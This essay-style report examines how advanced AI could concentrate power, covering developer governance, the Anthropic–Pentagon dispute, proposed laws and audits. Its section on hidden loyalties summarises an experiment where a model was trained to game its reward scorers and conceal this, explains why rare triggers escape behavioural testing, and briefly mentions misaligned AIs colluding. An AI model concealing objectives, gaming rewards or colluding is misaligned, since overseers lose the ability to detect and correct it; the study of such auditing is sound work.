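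A model six months behind the leading models can still do a great deal. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser on its own, for about $1,000 each. Public models this capable make it harder for any one group to monopolise such abilities, but they also make those abilities available to criminals, and nobody can recall a model once it is public.

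These comparisons probably understate the leaders' advantage because they count only released models, and, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that, the open-weight model is really seven months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses in internet cryptography with models that nobody outside the companies could test. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training their own systems on its answers. But open-weight developers have unreleased models too, which offsets part of the hidden lead.

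Having the same model does not give people the same power either. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Someone with a downloaded model and a few chips can run a few copies, while a company with large data centres can run vast numbers. Downloads therefore help stop a leader from having a skill that nobody else has, but they do less to stop it from using that skill on a much larger scale.

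### How likely researchers think it is

No such takeover has happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases and have asked experts for their judgement instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, but each expert judged likelihood only for the risks within their own expertise.

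On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, and an 11 percent chance if they took practical and cost-effective measures. When asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often, by 26.8 percent.

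The 18 percent covers more than the chance of rule by a few people within five years. The definition of power centralization included any concentration of power or resources that led to unfair distribution and more inequality. A catastrophe could be a global collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of yearly world output. Different experts may have had very different events in mind.

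The study's 95 percent interval for the average, 12.1 to 24.8 percent, shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. Power centralization was also among the risks where the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

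nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter, addresses the takeover itself. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Someone who gave those two conditions together a 50 percent chance would get about 12 percent from this scenario, before counting any takeover that happened without them.

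The estimate comes from the author's gut judgements and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut judgements. Splitting a question into steps can expose a weak assumption, but small errors in the steps compound. If a takeover needs four things to go right and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 6 percent. At 60 percent each it is 13 percent, and at 40 percent each it is under 3 percent. Few people could confidently say which input is correct. The author acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

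Even if the 23 percent figure is accurate, the outcome is far from inevitable. But the threshold of 25 people is strict. It would exclude a ruling party committee of 200 that no one could remove, which would be an extreme concentration of power by most other standards.

The comparison between routes may be more useful than the total, because a tendency to guess too high or too low would affect them all. Most of the risk that nonplus sees comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by company heads come to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. A reader named Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, likewise thought that governments were much more likely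 to take partial or full control of AI companies than to lose to them. A president or dictator already commands an army and a police force, and would need AI mainly to make sure they obeyed.

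## Who holds power over the most capable AI today

Executives at a few companies decide which frontier models to build, what those models will refuse to do and who may use them. Suppliers, boards, investors, staff and governments can each block some of those decisions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control depends on who has it and at what level, and someone who can replace a company's directors may have no say in what its models do. It is also hard to tell how effective a formal check is until somebody uses it. That has happened at least twice, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

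### Chip and cloud suppliers

NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Any of the three could delay the whole industry. So far, governments have used this power more than the companies have. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has sometimes relaxed the limits, and the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

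Most AI developers also rent computing power from cloud companies. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A large supplier that cut Anthropic off could cripple its service, but would then have to find another customer for the chips. Amazon and Google both rent computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google sells a rival model. Their shares carry no votes, so any power they have over the company comes from their contracts.

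### Who can remove the chief executive

In an American company, the board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so power over the board matters most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, sets out who controls the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors, which is four of seven according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

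On paper, the four directors the trust elects could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. His sister Daniela chairs the board. The trustees include a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. One of the five trustee seats is empty. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

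Public investors have almost no say at Anthropic. They decide how the founders' special share votes only if most of the founders cannot agree, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the other holdings Lichtenberg reports. In November, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers cannot vote the managers out, but they can refuse to buy more shares later, and a company with such large commitments may well need to sell them more.

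The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that runs OpenAI's business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A majority of the Foundation's board, which includes chief executive Sam Altman, could therefore force him out. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months (Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025)). The Foundation owned 26 percent of the company when this structure took effect, so the other shareholders would have needed about 90 percent of their own votes to remove a director if the Foundation opposed it.

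Altman may also have a smaller daily role than his title suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now runs day-to-day operations.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no comparable trust or nonprofit. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each, which together give them just over half of all votes, according to the company's annual reports. Acting together, but not alone, they could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

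Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, discloses much less. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, runs it. In 2024 the e-commerce group Alibaba reported buying about 36 percent of Moonshot for $800 million, though later investors have probably diluted that stake. The Chinese government could almost certainly force a change, whoever has the votes. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after Jack Ma, who controlled it, criticised them in public.

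### Who decides what models do and who may use them

Company staff write the rules for how a model should behave. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and managers can change either document without asking anyone outside the company. A company can easily drop its own limits, as Google's managers did in February 2025 when they removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

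Chinese developers have less freedom. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could sway public opinion must pass a government security assessment. But once a developer such as Moonshot publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to ignore the restrictions built into it.

Executives also decide on releases. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's safety committee can intervene. Anthropic's filing is less clear about who has the final say on a powerful but dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide. The filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026),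 in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

Before release, a company's managers largely choose which staff, partners and officials may use a model. Companies have discovered weaknesses in internet cryptography, which shows how much that choice can matter. In the United States, no general law requires an outside body to approve their choice, and bills that would give regulators more control over advanced models have not passed. In China, a 2017 law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services.

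| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who decides how models behave | Who decides who may use unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; the trust elects most of its members | Management | Management |
| OpenAI | The board; the Foundation appoints all of its members | Management, though the safety committee can require changes | Management, under the safety committee's oversight |
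| Google | Alphabet's board; Page and Brin can together replace it | Management | Management |
| Moonshot AI | Unclear from public documents; the state could probably force a change | Management, within state rules; users, once they have the weights | Management; the state can demand help |

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, and the other two were Altman and Brockman.

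Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss Altman, but almost everyone else with power over the company opposed the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

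The directors could remove Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Ferdinand Lassalle's threat to resign in 1864 had worked for much the same reason. Staff can check executives, but here they protected one from his board. If AI did most of a company's research, that leverage would pass from the staff to whoever controlled the AI.

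An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis therefore suggests that a board may be unable to remove a popular chief executive. It is weaker evidence that a board would be unable to stop a dangerous release, because staff might be less willing to resign over one delayed model.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained commitments from it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

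Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, considers this a substantial improvement, because the original plan would have left the nonprofit with no more control than a minority shareholder. But before the restructuring, the mission took priority in all of the company's decisions, and now it takes priority only in decisions about safety and security.

The two boards also have nearly the same members, so most of the Foundation's directors would have to supervise themselves. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second such director.

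Financial incentives may make them more reluctant to do so. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias release decisions towards speed. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also considering a stock market listing in 2027. A listing could add many shareholders with a reason to oppose a delay.

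The attorneys general are probably the more important addition, because they can sue and do not need the staff's cooperation. But they can act only if they find out that directors have breached their duties or the agreement. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such companies must disclose so little that outsiders can hardly judge how well they are governed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

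The second conflict was between a company's managers and their own government. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered in January 2026 that Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

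President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the federal government. Hegseth went further, barring military contractors from doing any business with the company and designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic put its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The two laws led to two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public views and had not given it enough notice or a chance to respond. She read the law as covering threats such as sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation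 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The other designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Challenges under that law go directly to the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in the Pentagon's systems. Restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's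 opinions, and had given the company a fair chance to object.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different measures under different laws, and neither court has to follow the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when contractors use them. It may not forbid those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business, and civilian agencies are free to buy Claude. Both courts accepted that the military can choose its suppliers. But Lin found that the government acted in retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that the dispute was only about a contract.

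The rulings also seem to differ on how much control Anthropic kept. Lin found that once the Pentagon was using Claude, the company had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual prohibitions and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The appeals court was concerned about refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a model may refuse some requests without its developer learning of them.

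Both cases may continue. Weinger reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the DC Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

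Neither side could force the other to give in. Hegseth did not get his contract term, and Anthropic could not stop the military from going to another company for a model without such limits. The penalty hurt Anthropic but did not ruin it, as its $79 billion share sale shows. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to accept the term.

### Whether a company or a government should set the limits

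The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, but they did not choose Anthropic's founders or trustees. The appeals court's majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. It also took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Missile makers do not choose targets, and giving a few executives a veto over national defence would also be a worrying concentration of power.

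Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. In February Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit surveillance that legislators had never considered. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so Anthropic was claiming a right to refuse a sale rather than a veto over policy.

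The government's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can see many of the results of a war and punish the leaders who chose it, while surveillance is mostly secret and can help a government identify and intimidate its opponents. Winning an election is a poor reason to trust a government with a tool that could weaken the next one. But a company's contract terms are an unreliable safeguard, because its managers can change them at will, and Anthropic had already loosened its own. Legislation would bind every supplier and every administration if courts enforced it.

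### What the European Union can already require

The European Union (EU) has such legislation for civilian AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

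The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Losing access to the EU market would probably cost a frontier developer more.

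The Act does not cover military uses, so it could not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon even if that dispute had arisen in Europe. It also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has much stronger powers over the models companies sell than over more capable ones they have not released.

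## Which rules could keep power over AI divided

Cotra would require companies to put every model they use internally on sale to anyone, because a small group could gain most from a model it keeps to itself. A company with a new model that excelled at hacking or strategy would have to let rivals, newspapers and governments buy it. The company could not use the model internally if it was too dangerous to sell.

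The rule works only if someone outside the company knows what runs in its data centres, so Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance. A company could still describe months of internal use as testing, or charge a price that few customers could pay. It would also keep most of its chips, and could run far more copies of its models than any customer. Secrecy also sometimes protects people. Under a strict version of the rule, the models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography could have gone on sale before anyone had replaced the vulnerable encryption.

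Davidson and colleagues recommend a looser arrangement, in which companies share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. For example, a legislature's auditors, a court and a few rival companies might get a model before the public does. This limits misuse, but whoever chooses the recipients can leave out their opponents.

### AI that obeys the law before its owner

Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that an AI agent should be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. Earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, but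 O'Keefe and his co-authors point out that current models can read and reason about laws as written, so developers could train them to follow many more. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does on corporations.

They consider this most urgent in government and for the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It would restore something like the refusals that defeated Kapp in 1920. If an AI agent refuses to help arrest a legislature, the plotters have to find people willing to do it.

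A government could enforce the rule by refusing to buy AI that doesn't comply with it, but the leaders who most need restraining are the least likely to do this. The law also permits a great deal. Hegseth asked Anthropic for "any lawful use", and a law-following model would have given him that, even if he wanted it to combine legally purchased records of Americans' movements. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, so an AI that followed German law after that would have followed whatever laws his cabinet made.

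Unclear law is a more common problem. Two American courts took months to review the government's treatment of Anthropic and disagreed about the government's motives, while an AI agent might have minutes to decide whether an order is legal. Refusing whenever it is unsure could paralyse an army, but obeying whenever it is unsure would let a clever lawyer justify most orders to it. The proposal is therefore strongest against flagrant crimes, such as ignoring a lost election, and many coups involve crimes of this kind. But anyone who controls a model's training can remove its respect for the law, which is easier than replacing a human officer's conscience.

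### Finding a hidden loyalty

Davidson and colleagues want outsiders to audit AI systems for secret loyalties. An experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues report in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) gives some idea of what auditors would need. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score an AI's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that tried to discover this objective succeeded. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

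The teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had tampered with the training data to mislead them. A chief executive who planted a loyalty would probably destroy the evidence. Testing behaviour alone offers little protection, because the loyalty may affect behaviour very rarely. If it affects one situation in a million, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of triggering it. Auditors would therefore need to monitor training as it happens, which means working inside the company.

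They would also need independence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to look too hard. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and a year later Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud.

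Governments can protect themselves further by buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues also recommend. How governments divide the work among suppliers matters more than how many they use. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 5 percent chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its AI. If each runs a third of an army's drones, and a third is enough for a coup, the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, which is worse than the 5 percent chance with a single supplier. If the drones can fire only when all three systems agree, a coup would require all three suppliers to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

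Requiring agreement would slow the army down and let any one system block an order. The calculation also assumes that the suppliers fail independently, but Cotra expects companies to train their systems in broadly similar ways and warns that badly misaligned AIs might cooperate even across opposing armies.

### Three bills before Congress

No general American law requires any of these protections. Each of the three main proposals in Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

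| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |

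The SAFE AI Act would do most to prevent one company from pulling far ahead in secret, because it would require tests before a company used a model internally. A licence that applied only to releases would let a company keep its strongest model for itself. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, the process most likely to turn a short lead into a long one. To set such limits well, CAISI would need to know how much AI is already developing its own successors. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track this, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

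Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary would receive emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every five and a half months, it will grow almost tenfold in those 18 months.

These bills would mainly move power from company managers to officials, and the president can fire the commerce secretary. A president could therefore have a company's releases blocked because it had annoyed him, much as Hegseth used procurement law against Anthropic. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but how well that would protect companies depends largely on whether courts could reverse a decision quickly.

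State laws offer some protection against concentrated power over AI, because state officials answer to different voters than federal officials do. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden some state rules. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

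Regulation can also entrench the companies it regulates. An audit that costs $10 million would take 1 percent of a $1 billion development budget but 20 percent of a $50 million one. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this by placing more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed annual independent audits.

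Large companies also try to write the rules themselves. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

All three proposals will lapse if they have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

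### An inspectorate, a merger or a takeover

National laws don't settle how many frontier developers there should be. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026) reports that Altman gave OpenAI's staff three possible answers in October 2026. An international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could enforce safety standards on every developer. The main laboratories could merge into something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and supply models to member countries. Alternatively, one company whose AI had learned to improve itself could use its new wealth to take computing power from all the others and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

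Altman favoured the inspectorate and said of the takeover, "Obviously I think that one's terrible" (The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026)). He called the takeover the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The name is hardly fair to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 about burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an act might be needed to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He now campaigns for an international halt, not for one company's victory.

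The merger shows most clearly why safety and divided power can conflict. A company in a race can spend only as long on safety as its lead allows, and Cotra accepts that keeping several companies evenly matched would leave them less time for it. A single project with no rivals could stop for a year if its researchers found something alarming, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. But nobody outside could match its AI, and customers and staff could not leave for a rival. Anyone who captured its leadership would immediately gain power that they could otherwise get only by defeating several companies.

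Merging only the American companies might allow only a short pause. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so the merged project could pause for about that long, plus any lead it had kept private. A longer pause would require China to join or fall further behind. CERN is also a misleading precedent, because governments can share discoveries about particles without worrying that one member will use them to conquer the rest.

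An inspectorate would leave several developers in place and add a check on each. Such checks can fail, as the IAEA's have. Iraq hid a weapons programme from its inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency cannot punish violations itself, only refer them to the UN Security Council, where all five countries with vetoes have nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would probably be weakest against the United States and China, where most frontier AI is built. But even if it failed, there would still be rivals to resist any one developer, which would not be true of a merged project whose safeguards failed.

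Altman acknowledged that both the inspectorate and the merger would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and said that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime (Long Yue (2026), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*). Every other developer can say the same, so an agreement would need someone able to enforce it.

### Competition and its costs

Several competing developers can keep one another in check without a regulator. Customers can leave a company that abuses its position, and rivals have the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty in its models. Governments with a choice of suppliers can demand evidence that a model is safe. Open-weight models limit developers' power further, because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

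The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the largest technology companies benefit when people regard their dominance as inevitable, and cites antitrust cases against Google and Meta as evidence that it is not. Those cases have achieved less than the institute hoped. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, but a year later declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Meta won its case in November 2025.

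Competition also puts dangerous tools in more hands. If each of n groups with a powerful model has a 1 percent chance of using it for a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 5 percent for five groups and more than 99 percent for 500. The formula assumes that an attack succeeds regardless of who else has the model, so it overstates the danger where defenders can use the same model to protect themselves. Defenders can often do this in computer security, if they have time to fix the flaws the model finds. They may not be able to protect people from an engineered virus, because it might spread much faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. So it may make sense to share a model that is good at finding software flaws, after a delay for repairs, while restricting one that can design pathogens.

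### Whether to stop building superintelligence

An effective ban on developing superintelligence would prevent anyone from using it to seize power and rule without other people's cooperation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. Most supporters of a ban want it because they fear losing control of the AI itself.

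Some people in the industry now support milder limits. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step.

Enforcing a ban would itself take considerable power. Somebody would have to track advanced chips, inspect data centres in every major country and punish violators. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The surveillance would also have to grow. Researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a project needs C chips today, then after t months it would need

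C × 2^(−t/8)

A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 550 after five years. Inspectors who began by checking a few dozen enormous data centres would end up searching ordinary server rooms, unless governments also restricted research into better methods.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the power to forbid something is narrower than the power to build it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023 and has not come to dominate anyone. But it could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after the country joined. Most armies had also found those weapons fairly easy to give up, and superintelligence would be far more tempting.

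The greatest danger in a ban on superintelligence is an exemption for its enforcers. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and a similar exemption for government laboratories would create the monopoly that the ban was supposed to prevent. A ban would therefore divide power only if the United States, China and the other enforcers could inspect one another. Even then, it would leave existing AI in use, and a government can read its citizens' messages or replace many of its clerks without superintelligence.

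## Whether people with unchecked power use it well

All of these rules could fail, leaving one person or a small group in control of a superintelligence that obeys them. What happened to everyone else would then depend on what those people wanted. The influence claim assumes that rulers whom nobody can stop are at least open to doing good. Some optimists go further and argue that such a ruler would probably treat people well without much persuasion.

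### The case for a benevolent ruler

The optimistic argument starts from the observation that most people wish others more good than harm, if only slightly. They give a little to charity, look after their pets and rarely hurt anyone for fun. On this view, rulers have mostly been cruel because they needed something. They seized crops and labour because they had no other source of wealth, and they killed rivals because losing power often meant death. Leopold II's agents in the Congo, for example, were cruel because they wanted rubber. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have machines to make him rich and no rivals to fear, so he would give up almost nothing by being kind.

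A simple model shows how little goodwill this might take. Suppose a ruler divides the world's wealth between his own spending, c, and everyone else's, g, and that extra money matters less the more there already is. He chooses c and g to maximise

ln(c) + a × ln(g)

where a is how much he cares about others compared with himself. His best choice gives everyone else a share of a / (1 + a). If a is only 0.01, that is about 1 percent. But if AI had made the world a thousand times richer than it is now, 1 percent would come to more than $130,000 a year for each person alive, about ten times today's average.

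Optimists add that ignorance caused many of the worst disasters under dictators. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people probably starved. A truthful superintelligence could have corrected the figures. Optimists also expect a ruler's character to improve. People who have to fight for power learn to be suspicious and ruthless, but someone who was permanently safe could spend decades reflecting and might grow kinder.

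### What abundance does not change

The model assumes that a ruler gets less from each extra dollar he spends on himself. That is plausible for food and palaces but not for every ambition. If he wants to fill the galaxy with monuments, and each new one pleases him as much as the first, the amount he gives away stops growing as he gets richer.

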